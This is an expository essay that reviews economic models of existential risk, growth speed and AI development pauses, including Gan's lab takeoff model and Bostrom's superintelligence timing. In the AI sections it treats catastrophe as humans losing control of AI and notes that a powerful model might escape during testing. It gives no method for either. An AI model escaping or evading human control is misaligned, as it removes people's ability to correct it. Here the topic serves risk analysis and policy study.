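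In Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rises and then falls, a pattern he calls the existential risk Kuznets curve. He proves the long-run fall but gets the earlier rise from simulation. The hazard rises at first because nearly all workers are in consumption today, so economic growth outweighs the shift into safety. In the simulation, civilisation has a 19.3 percent chance of surviving indefinitely from today, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.64. A different starting hazard would give a very different figure, and Aschenbrenner calls the exercise an illustration, not a calibration.

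The curve would give a reason to expect existential risk to fall as society grows richer, which arguments about existential risk often lack. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high estimate of existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk were 20 percent in every century forever, a society that survived this century could expect to last only about four more. Preventing a catastrophe now is worth far more if the risk will later decline, and Thorstad complains that people have mostly asserted that decline without defending it. But the simulated rise and fall takes many hundreds of years, and Aschenbrenner concedes that someone looking at a few centuries around the present would see only rising risk. The historical record so far is therefore consistent with both his curve and one that never turns down.

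### Is the hazard equation right?

The planner's behaviour follows from fairly ordinary economics, but the hazard equation has much less support, and several results depend on its details.

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a forum post in a series by Alex Holness-Tofts and Ben Snodin, suggests letting ε and β differ between technologies or change over time. This matters most for the conclusion that catastrophe is unavoidable. Suppose ε is 0.7 and β is 0.3 today, but better safety methods will one day raise β to 0.8. Anyone using today's values would wrongly conclude that catastrophe is unavoidable, because civilisation will be in the safest row of the table once β rises.

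This conclusion also depends on where growth comes from. Aschenbrenner argues that halting population growth would bring only temporary relief, because growth in safety technology relies on a growing population and would eventually stop too. But if the population is constant and technology improves by itself at rate g, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, the term (ε − β) × n disappears. A society that held its consumption constant while its safety goods grew would then lower the hazard by β × g every year, however large ε was. Holness-Tofts and Snodin's series raises the possibility that machines could replace human population growth, which would restore the original problem, since more workers of any sort would mean more production and more danger.

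Another assumption is that danger comes from producing things, not from knowing how to make them, so a weapon design does no harm until someone builds it. But *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* also considers technologies that are dangerous as soon as someone discovers them. Consuming less or moving workers out of consumption goods would not make such a technology safe, so a society would have to choose its research differently.

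In the discussion under Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a reader asked why the hazard should stay high if growth stopped and nobody invented anything. Trammell agreed that the model leaves out experiments that might go wrong, but he guessed that most of the present hazard comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. He suggested that if the hazard were 1 percent per century, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent.

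For AI, the slowness of the curve is a more serious problem than its shape. The same reader pointed out that people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100 years, while the hazard in the simulation rises throughout the next century. Another commenter, Alex HT, agreed that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the later benefits of wealth never come. He added that other parameter values, such as much faster growth, could shorten the curve to decades. But faster growth would not be enough if attitudes and institutions took just as long to respond.

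AI already shows some sign of the wealth effect. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* notes that money for AI safety seemed to come from richer people, such as the donors behind Open Philanthropy, while money for AI capabilities came indirectly from ordinary customers. But a few rich donors with unusual interests are weak evidence of what a society would do if everyone were as rich.

### One planner and no rivals

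Aschenbrenner's model has a single planner who decides for the whole world, so it has no competing countries or companies and therefore no race. Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, raised this as his main objection, which a commenter quoted in the forum discussion. He thinks the model assumes away "approximately all of the problem". A planner for the whole world, he says, would spend nothing on nuclear weapons and would have prepared properly for a coronavirus pandemic after the SARS outbreak.

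Aschenbrenner grants in his draft that protection from existential risk is a global public good and that the real world is unlikely to provide enough of it. He defends the planner as a rough guide to what institutions will aim at over centuries, and as a limit on what even perfect institutions could achieve for an impatient public. His claim is therefore about what a well-governed rich society would want, which is much weaker than a forecast of what rich societies will do.

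Shulman's objection combines two problems, free riding and fear of a rival, and wealth affects them differently. In a world of ten equal countries, each country pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only a tenth of the benefit, so it acts as though the future were worth a tenth as much. Wealth can eventually make up for this free riding, because the value of life grows roughly as consumption^(γ−1). The required tenfold rise in that value takes about ten times the consumption if γ is 2 and about a hundred times if γ is 1.5. At 1 percent growth a year, consumption takes 460 years to rise a hundredfold, so free riding delays the response to wealth by a very long time but does not remove it.

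Fear of a rival can remove a richer society's reason to put more research into safety. Suppose a country can build a dangerous military system that raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point but lowers the country's chance of being conquered by 5 points. Its citizens regard conquest as half as bad as death. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 times the value of their future, and the expected loss is 0.01 times that value, so they build the system. If they become ten times richer and their future becomes ten times more valuable, the benefit and the loss both grow tenfold, and they still build it. Wealth even makes the decision easier, because the money the system costs matters less to them.

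Shulman writes that fear of losing to a rival can motivate dangerous spending "no matter how high consumption levels are". If both countries build the same system, neither is safer from conquest, and both face 2 points of added risk instead of 1.

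## Does faster technological progress raise or lower total risk?

If people buy more safety as they grow richer, faster growth should bring a safer society sooner, but it also brings dangerous technologies sooner. In the 2024 edition of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare these effects by adding up the hazard over all future time. They conclude that speeding up technology across the board usually lowers this total or leaves it unchanged. They assume that protection improves as technology advances and not simply as years pass, which matters a great deal for safety knowledge.

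### Passing through the same levels faster

In their simplest model there is no policy, and the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. A includes protective technologies such as vaccines as well as dangerous ones such as engineered pathogens, so the hazard rate can rise or fall as A grows. Technology always moves through the same levels in the same order, and only the speed can change.

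Cumulative hazard is normally a sum over time, but a society whose technology keeps advancing passes through each level once, so the sum can also run over levels. Each level then contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time the society spends there:

cumulative hazard = ∫ hazard(A) dt = ∫ hazard(A) ÷ pace(A) dA

Here pace(A) is the speed of progress at level A, in units of technology per year. A society that gains 2 units a year spends half a year on each, so the formula divides the hazard by the pace (a change of variables). Since the pace appears only in the denominator, going faster can never increase the total.

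Suppose a society must pass through three levels of technology before it reaches one that carries no risk. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year at the first level, 1 percent at the second and 0.1 percent at the third. If the society spends 50 years at each level, its cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.6, and the probability of catastrophe is 45 percent. If it spends 25 years at each level, the cumulative hazard halves to 0.3, and the probability falls to 26 percent.

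For decades, the faster society has the higher cumulative risk of catastrophe. After 50 years its risk is 24 percent, against 5 percent for the slower society. The two risks are equal after 75 years, when the faster society reaches safety and the slower one still has half of its cumulative hazard ahead. Someone who cares mainly about the next 50 years would therefore have a good reason to prefer the slower path, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that concern for the short term can justify slowing down.

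If the hazard rate does not fall fast enough, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary speed-up then removes only a finite amount, so the total stays infinite. A permanent speed-up can make the total finite. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a year divided by A. If A starts at 1 and grows by 1 every year, the cumulative hazard grows without limit. If A instead equals (1 + t)² after t years, the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.01, and civilisation has a 99 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

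Going back to a safer past would not help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate was perhaps much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

The argument has two large gaps, both acknowledged in the paper. The model gives no reason to think the hazard rate will eventually fall, so anyone who speeds up progress on this basis is hoping that it will. The result also covers only speeding up all progress at once. In practice, people can speed up vaccines while holding back pathogen engineering, which may well lower risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research together.

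### A planner who can buy safety

To supply a reason for the hazard to fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner. A is now the most that society could consume. The planner chooses the fraction x that it does consume, and the rest goes to safety. The hazard rate is

hazard = c × A^α × x^β

where c sets the initial danger, α measures how strongly technology adds to the danger, and β how strongly restraint reduces it. (These exponents differ from the α and β in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft.) With α above zero, new technology always adds danger unless the planner responds.

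Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. Since consumption equals A × x, the hazard can be written as c × A^(α−β) × consumption^β. If society keeps consumption constant and spends all the gains from technology on safety, the hazard falls only if β exceeds α. With α at 1 and β at 2, each doubling of A then halves the hazard. If β were no greater than α, only a fall in consumption to zero could prevent catastrophe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as destroying civilisation by other means.

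The planner gives up consumption until the last 1 percent costs as much utility as the added safety is worth. Once this requires any sacrifice at all, the hazard rate satisfies

hazard = consumption^(1−γ) ÷ (β × v)

where γ is the curvature of utility and v is the discounted value of the future. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls as people grow richer, through the same wealth effect as in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft.

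The result is an existential risk Kuznets curve. At first the planner sacrifices no consumption, and the hazard rises at α times the growth rate of technology. After a turning point, the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption. The simulation sets α to 1, β to 2, γ to 1.5 and technology growth to 2 percent a year. In the long run, x, the share the planner keeps, shrinks by 1.2 percent a year, while consumption still grows by 0.8 percent. Better technology raises the hazard by 2 percent a year and the fall in x lowers it by 2.4 percent, for a net fall of 0.4 percent.

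The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The simulated hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years. The probability of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent, compared with 19.3 percent in Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation, though neither figure is an estimate of the real odds.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the simulation to estimate the effect of a sudden ten-year jump in technology. Society would skip the next ten years' cumulative hazard of about 0.011, and the probability of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. A longer-lasting speed-up has a further benefit, because a planner who expects faster growth also expects a more valuable future, and so may restrain consumption more strictly today.

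Growth that slows down may not give civilisation any chance of surviving indefinitely. With the same parameters, if technology grew only as a power of time, that power would have to be above 5. If γ is below 1, catastrophe is eventually certain, and faster growth can bring it sooner. A society that stopped advancing at a primitive level might face a tiny hazard and last a very long time on average, while a growing one would soon reach a higher hazard that never goes away.

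### Step risk and the safest speed

All of this concerns state risk. To include step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the pace of progress as well:

hazard = c × A^α × pace^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how much more dangerous it is to run many risky experiments at once. If x is fixed, doubling the pace through a range of levels multiplies the cumulative hazard of that range by 2^(ζ−1), so the hazard halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2. Jones's Russian roulette model has ζ = 1, so the speed of progress doesn't affect this hazard until society decides to stop.

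Speed is less harmful when the planner responds to the added danger. Once the planner is sacrificing consumption, a brief speed-up lowers the cumulative hazard as long as ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's β and γ. With a ζ of 2, briefly doubling the pace then lowers the hazard of the technology levels involved by about a third instead of doubling it. But this depends on one sacrifice protecting against all the experiments under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way, because it costs the same however many laboratories it guards against, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model is not a thorough study of step risk and that the effect of speed on step risk remains ambiguous.

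When state risk and step risk are both present, there can be a safest speed. This is the main subject of the December 2025 edition, in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A simple case with ζ at 2 and no policy shows why. If the state hazard is h a year and the step hazard is k × pace² a year, then

hazard per unit of technology = h ÷ pace + k × pace

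Going faster shrinks the h term and enlarges the k term. Suppose that a stretch of progress takes 100 years at today's pace, that h is 0.1 percent a year, and that the step hazard at today's pace is 0.025 percent a year:

| Pace, relative to today's | Cumulative state hazard | Cumulative step hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
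| 4 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 0.200 | 0.2125 |

The safest pace is the square root of h ÷ k, here twice today's. If the state hazard h were a hundred times smaller, the safest pace would be a fifth of today's. A permanent standstill is safest only if h is zero, because the only risk then comes from dangerous experiments, which a standstill avoids.

Below the safest pace, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk, so there is no trade-off. Above it, any further increase in speed adds risk. Nobody has measured h, k or ζ for the real world, so nobody knows whether we are below or above the safest pace. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's essay on the paper, treats it as a case against slowing down almost anywhere and concludes that risk "is outrun". That goes much too far, because a society in the table that moves at four times today's pace would lower its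 risk by slowing to twice today's pace. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, more carefully says that faster growth can raise or lower existential risk depending on how it affects protection.

### When protection runs on the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct a counterexample in which the effect on protection decides the matter. The hazard rate is proportional to technology, and x now stands for policies and tools that improve steadily with time, whatever the state of technology:

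hazard = A × x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2) and A = (1 + t)^k

so that

hazard = (1 + t)^(k−2)

The exponent k sets how fast technology grows. A sum of this kind is finite only if the hazard falls faster than 1 ÷ (1 + t), which requires k to be below 1. The cumulative hazard is then 1 ÷ (1 − k). To get realistic magnitudes, let t be in centuries and multiply the hazard by 0.1, so that it starts at about 0.1 percent a year:

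| k | Hazard per century after nine centuries | Cumulative hazard | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 0.001 | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 82 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 1 | 37 percent |
| 1 | 0.01 | Infinite | Zero |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | Infinite | Zero |

The hazard rate falls in every row. With k at 1.5, it drops by two thirds in nine centuries and keeps falling, but catastrophe is still certain because the rate falls too slowly. People in that world could see the danger decline all their lives and wrongly conclude that civilisation was on its way to safety.

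Faster progress is harmful here because the hazard at a given level of technology now depends on when society reaches that level. Suppose technology speeds up so that society reaches a certain level when (1 + t) is half as large as it would have been. Society passes through that level in half the time, but x is four times as high, so the level contributes about twice as much hazard as before. A standstill is the safest path in this case, although it guarantees catastrophe when the hazard depends only on technology.

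The same split applies to safety knowledge. Take the society with three levels of technology again, and let it accumulate knowledge that halves the hazard every 25 years when it spends 50 years at each level. Knowledge that grows with technology would halve the hazard with every half-level of progress, at any speed. Knowledge that grows with time would halve the hazard every 25 years, at any speed. The probabilities of catastrophe are then:

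| Safety knowledge | 50 years at each level | 25 years at each level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 percent | 26 percent |
| Grows with technology | 9 percent | 5 percent |
| Grows with time | 9 percent | 11 percent |

The two kinds of knowledge protect the slow society equally well, so nobody who saw only that society could tell which kind it had. They protect it differently once it speeds up.

Safety knowledge that grows with time favours slower progress only if it grows quickly compared with the time spent at each level. If the hazard takes 100 years to halve, the slower society faces a 30 percent risk and the faster one 21 percent, because the extra decades of exposure add more risk than the knowledge gained in them removes. If the hazard takes 12.5 years to halve, the slower society faces a 2.7 percent risk and the faster one 4.7 percent.

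The AI models mostly assume that safety knowledge grows with calendar time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safe level of capability rises with time alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that under Gan's equation, a lab with a constant safety yield and a fixed safety share learns at a constant rate in calendar time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes a version for technology in general, in which a harmful technology may become harmless at some rate over time, and this rate falls as society uses the technology more widely. Going slowly gives laws, institutions and safety research time to catch up.

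A safety yield that rises with capability does not by itself change this. In Gan's model, the knowledge that a lab gains while its capability rises by one unit is

σ(F) × y(s) ÷ pace

The yield σ may be much higher for advanced models, but doubling the pace of progress still halves what the lab learns about safety at each level. Safety knowledge would grow with technology only if whatever doubled the pace of capability research also doubled the pace of safety research. AI systems that do research could have this effect if they were equally good at both. If they are better at capability research, for instance because it is easier to check whether a model is more capable than whether it is safer, the lab learns less about safety at each level as progress speeds up.

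Hazard adds up the same way in the growth models and the AI models, since Gan uses the same change of variables to derive the effect of slowing down without safety knowledge. The two groups differ in their assumptions about protection.

In practice, protection depends partly on calendar time and partly on technology. Passing laws, negotiating treaties, training safety researchers and observing how a system behaves over long use all take time, and a richer or more advanced society can speed them up only somewhat. Technological progress brings disease sequencing, better tools for inspecting AI models, and the money to pay for them. No one has worked out how much of the protection against any major risk comes from each.

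### Objections

Thorstad complains that people assert the "time of perils" without defending it, and he has a more specific objection to the Kuznets curve argument. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about one of his papers, he considers the curve the best argument that risk will decline, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, in which case a rich society's willingness to consume less gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

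Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that the 2024 model escapes this criticism because technology raises the hazard directly in it. That is true, but the model still assumes that society can remove as much of the danger as it likes by giving up enough consumption, and that this gets easier as technology advances. It is unclear what a society could buy to protect itself from a pathogen that anyone could make at home. Restraint might do little, in which case β would be small. If β were no greater than α, catastrophe would be certain, and the speed of progress would not affect the probability of surviving indefinitely. The reply therefore defends the claim that faster progress does not lower that probability, but it does not establish that the danger is temporary, so Thorstad's doubt about that remains reasonable.

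People may also fail to notice the danger in time. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, restate the Kuznets result for an economy with humans still in charge. In their version, it holds only if people realise that the risk is mounting and nothing, such as a lack of coordination, prevents them from acting on it. Leigh's lecture makes the similar point that a growth path that looks efficient can be a bad choice if the true hazard is higher than decision-makers estimate.

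Faster progress is also more dangerous when people recognise hazards late. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and grows at the same rate as technology, and people need 50 years to recognise it and respond. The probability of catastrophe during those 50 years is 8 percent if technology grows by 2 percent a year, and 15 percent if it grows by 4 percent. Because the delay is fixed in years, a faster society reaches more advanced technology before it responds. If people instead learned of the danger from the technology itself, for example from accidents at each new level, faster progress would also bring recognition sooner.

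Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy can weaken or reverse their result. They reply that slowing down would lower total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Critics would therefore have to show such a failure, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that present policy on existential risk is far from optimal even at a conventional discount rate. For AI, the failure need not last long by historical standards. An 18-month takeoff leaves little time to correct it, and if people lose control of AI systems, there may be no one left who can spend the new wealth on safety.

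The case for speed is harder to apply to funding decisions. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts that standard economic models predict a gradual shift from growth to safety, and finds those models consistent with the data. Clancy describes Aschenbrenner's argument for acceleration as counterintuitive but valid in some scenarios. Under this argument, society accepts a larger risk each year in exchange for fewer years of risk, which is worthwhile only if acceleration makes society rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner.

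Science funding may not bring wealth and danger forward equally. Suppose a research programme brings a dangerous technology forward by ten years, and the technology adds 0.1 percent a year to the hazard until society is rich enough to control it. If the programme also makes society rich enough ten years sooner, the cumulative hazard does not change. If it brings that date forward by only one year, nine extra years of exposure add 0.009 to the cumulative hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result does not cover this case, because it applies only when every determinant of risk speeds up together. Funding safety research, by contrast, brings protection forward more than danger.

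Clancy quotes an argument that invention and development are "hardly separable from underlying scientific inquiry". If so, funders have limited power to speed up only the protective parts of science, and the effect of faster progress in general matters more to their decisions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that even people who care only about survival should often welcome technological advances, and should support measures against risk when these are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. They add that this is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from making regulation strict sooner.

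## Does slowing AI development lower risk while safety knowledge grows?

Slower progress can be safer when protection grows with time, as in Gan's model of a single AI lab, but a slower lab also runs dangerous models for longer. Gan's equations include both effects, so they give a condition for when a delay lowers total risk.

### A lab that speeds up its own research

Gan follows one lab through the takeoff period, with no rivals. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at its end. The lab's compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The lab divides it among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and capability grows at

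pace = (research productivity at F) × √(compute in capability research)

Better models do better research, so research productivity rises tenfold from start to end. Research speed scales with the square root of research compute, so a lab that halves its research compute slows down by only 29 percent. Safety knowledge scales down both the state hazard of the current model and the step hazard of advancing.

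The scenario combines the AI Futures Project's 75 percent probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, with the group's judgment that takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. A lab at full speed uses half of its compute for capability research, the usual 5 percent for safety, and the rest to serve customers. As its compute grows and better models do the research, the lab speeds up until it is advancing 28 times as fast as at the start. It covers the first half of the capability range in 15 months and the second half in 3. Gan assumes that danger rises steeply with capability, which puts three quarters of the cumulative hazard of 1.39 into those last 3 months.

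The safety yield comes from another of the group's judgments, that the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and solves for the yield that makes the pause produce 40 percent, which is 0.086 a month. Because the yield is chosen to produce that result, the scenario is not evidence that a year's pause would lower the risk this much. It is useful for working out what else would be true if the judgment were right.

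### When a month's wait pays

Suppose the lab stops advancing for a short time, keeps up its usual safety research, and then goes through the remaining levels at the same pace as it would have done anyway. There is no step hazard during the pause. The cost of waiting a month is therefore w, the state hazard of the current model after allowing for safety knowledge. A month of research adds σ, the safety yield, to the stock, which lowers every later hazard by roughly the fraction σ. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the month saves about σ × A. Waiting lowers the total risk when

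σ × A > w

With the scenario's numbers, the condition gives:

| Month in which the pause begins | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard saved by a month's research (σ × A) | State hazard of a month's wait (w) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

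Early on, the lab's model is fairly safe and almost all the risk is still to come, so waiting a month adds little risk, and the safety knowledge gained can greatly reduce later risk. Near the end, the model is very dangerous, so waiting a month adds much more risk, and there is little later risk left to reduce.

The same condition determines whether a long pause lowers risk. A one-year pause at the start adds 0.018 of hazard during the pause and cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The total of 0.51 corresponds to the 40 percent probability of catastrophe that Gan fitted. A one-year pause that begins in month 17 adds 1.37 during the pause and cuts the later hazard by only 0.43, so the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 90 percent.

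With the usual safety research, pausing is worthwhile until month 15.9. If the lab moves its capability-research compute into safety during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

The condition does not depend on how dangerous AI is overall. If every hazard were a tenth as large, both sides of the condition would be too, so the answer would not change. People who think the risk is 5 percent and people who think it is 75 percent can therefore agree that a pause would lower it, but disagree about whether the reduction justifies a pause.

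How the danger is spread over time does matter. In month 0 of the scenario, waiting would be worthwhile even if safety research were a fiftieth as productive, because the hazard ahead is nearly 600 times the monthly loss from waiting. If the hazard rate were instead constant for 18 months and came entirely from models in use, the hazard ahead would be w times the number of months left. Waiting would then be worthwhile only with more than 1 ÷ 0.086, or about 12, months to go, so the lab would have a reason to pause only in the first six months.

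Gan's baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because a top-expert AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. If the danger continued, safety knowledge gained late would reduce risk for longer. Waiting in month 17 would be worthwhile if the further cumulative hazard after the takeoff period were at least about 1.5.

### Slowing down without learning

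If safety research produces no knowledge, σ is zero and a pause only adds to cumulative hazard. A year's pause at the start adds 12 × 0.0024, or 0.028, and a later pause adds more.

A steady slowdown has the same problem. Cutting the share of compute in capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent stretches the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months. In the paper on racing labs, Gan finds that this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent with the fitted yield and the usual safety share. With no yield, it raises the probability by 5.4 percentage points. Even with the fitted yield, a steady slowdown lowers the risk less than a year's pause at the start, although the takeoff ends in month 30 either way. This is because the lab spends some of the extra time with more dangerous models and reaches the early levels with less extra safety knowledge.

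Another proposal would make the lab do its AI research with an older model, 21 months behind in the scenario. This rule slows the lab most late in the takeoff period, when its models are improving fastest and each extra month is most dangerous. With no yield, it raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points.

A pause can help even if nobody learns anything, because compute keeps growing during it. When a lab returns to its usual 50 percent share, it spends less time at each later level than it would have without the pause. In the scenario, a one-year pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8.

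If step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, the catch-up could cancel this benefit. The AI Futures Project worries about such a case, in which compute left unused under an international agreement leads to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. Without safety learning, then, the case for pausing is weak because it depends on a rapid catch-up being safe.

### Waiting to launch

Gan's pause condition is related to an earlier result from a 2021 model by Damon Binder. In the model, humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction and chooses when to launch a superintelligent system, which could remove the risk or cause extinction itself. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises the result as launching when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

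Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk of extinction, safety research lowers that risk by 10 percent a year, and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. The best time to launch is then about 38 years from now, when the launch risk has fallen to just under 1 percent. Before that date, another year of research lowers the launch risk by more than the background risk of waiting that year.

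Bostrom asks the same question for people alive today. Delay harms them much more, because they die of disease and old age while they wait. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, since good enough medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk that it would kill everyone was below 97 percent.

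Waiting can be worthwhile if safety improves with time. With the same 50 percent launch risk, falling by 10 percent a year, and all years of life valued equally, the best wait is about 9 years, which leaves a 19 percent risk at launch. Binder and Bostrom would treat the safety research in these examples the same way. The waits differ by almost 30 years because Binder measures the harm of waiting as a 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction, while Bostrom uses a 2.5 percent annual death rate.

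Bostrom also finds that very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, while progress in between leads to the longest waits. In the example, if the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, waiting would gain too little and people should launch at once. If it fell by 90 percent a year, they should wait less than two years, because the risk would soon be very low.

Whether these results support faster AI development depends on whose lives are counted. In a note introducing the paper, Bostrom writes that he planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it out for length. For anyone who gives much weight to future generations, a cost of waiting closer to Binder's is more appropriate. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

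### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator that wants to slow AI development may have to limit both the danger and the delay. In Gan's scenario, the regulator promises that the hazard rate will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The takeoff period can therefore last at most 30 months. The regulator must make both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

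The most capable model sets the minimum learning time. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, so meeting the ceiling requires a 57-fold cut, or 5.8 halvings. Even with all its compute in safety research, the lab needs at least 17.2 months of learning at the fitted yield. That fits within the 30 months as long as the yield is at least 57 percent (17.2 ÷ 30) of the fitted value. Below that, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit, because neither pausing nor reordering the work makes the lab learn any faster.

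If the regulator enforced only the ceiling, unproductive safety research would cause long delays. Under Gan's version of the rule, the delay is 12 months at the fitted yield, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Rules that fix how the lab divides its compute instead keep the development dates fixed, so the risk is higher if research turns out to be less productive.

A ceiling on the monthly hazard keeps total risk low only if the lab spends most of the period far below it. A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months would have a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed, even though the ceiling prevents the extreme hazards of the last few months.

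### Learning first, then replaying

The 57 percent minimum assumes that the lab never spends any compute on development. To find a policy that would actually work, Gan has the lab learn first and develop later, which he calls learn-then-replay:

1. For 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and leaves its model as it is.
2. By then its compute has quadrupled, so 12.5 percent of it is as much as 50 percent was a year earlier. With that share, the lab repeats the full-speed development path exactly one year late.
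3. During the repeat, the other 87.5 percent of compute goes to safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30.

This policy keeps both promises if the safety yield is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. At that yield, the lab gains 1.96 units of knowledge in the first year and 2.78 during the repeat, for a total of 4.74. This is more than the 4.05 in the minimum calculation because the lab is still advancing at the end and so also needs protection from step hazard. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results do not show whether any policy works.

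At the 69 percent yield, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. In exchange, customers lose all the service they would have received in the first two years. This is only 13 percent of the five-year total, because compute grows so fast that most of the service comes after month 30.

Gan does not weight services by the chance of survival. If a catastrophe ended all services, customers under learn-then-replay could expect, by a rough calculation, about 92 percent of the remaining 87 percent, or 80 percent of the five-year full-speed value. Customers of the full-speed lab could expect at most about 30 percent. With the scenario's numbers, learn-then-replay is therefore better even for people who care only about the services.

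A regulator who knew that the yield was at least the fitted value could ask for less. The learn-then-replay policy that gives up the least service would then have the lab learn for 7.5 months and share its compute more evenly afterwards. It would reduce five-year services by 4.1 percent and also leave an 8 percent risk. Better evidence about the yield would therefore cut the services lost to less than a third for the same promises. If the full-speed takeoff took 36 months instead of 18, the version with no customer service would reduce five-year services by 43 percent, because customers would get nothing until month 48 of 60.

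### When to do the learning

Learn-then-replay relies on knowledge from early models to protect much stronger ones. Gan tests this with a year-long pause in which the lab moves its capability-research compute into safety, then repeats the rest of the path. If the yield is constant and the knowledge lasts, the best time to pause is at the start, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The start is still best if the yield triples over the takeoff. If half of the early knowledge loses its value instead, the best time moves to month 2.1, but waiting until then brings almost no gain.

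Delaying the pause matters only when both things happen. The best pause then begins in month 9.2 and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. A ceiling can push the pause later still. With a ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet both commitments. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting safety knowledge, and later ones begin after the lab has exceeded the ceiling.

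Bostrom prefers a late pause more strongly. He expects a burst of safety progress in the weeks to months after researchers first have the actual advanced system to study, then about a year of slower but still fast progress. His advice for many cases, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to that point and pause briefly before full deployment.

Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous a powerful model is while researchers study it. In Bostrom's main version, people who wait face only ordinary mortality, about 2.5 percent a year. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the final model has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month even after the safety research done along the way, which means a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. If a lab can study such a model safely, Bostrom's late pause looks attractive. If the model might escape during the tests, the lab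 needs to do much of its learning beforehand.

### Finding out whether the technology is dangerous

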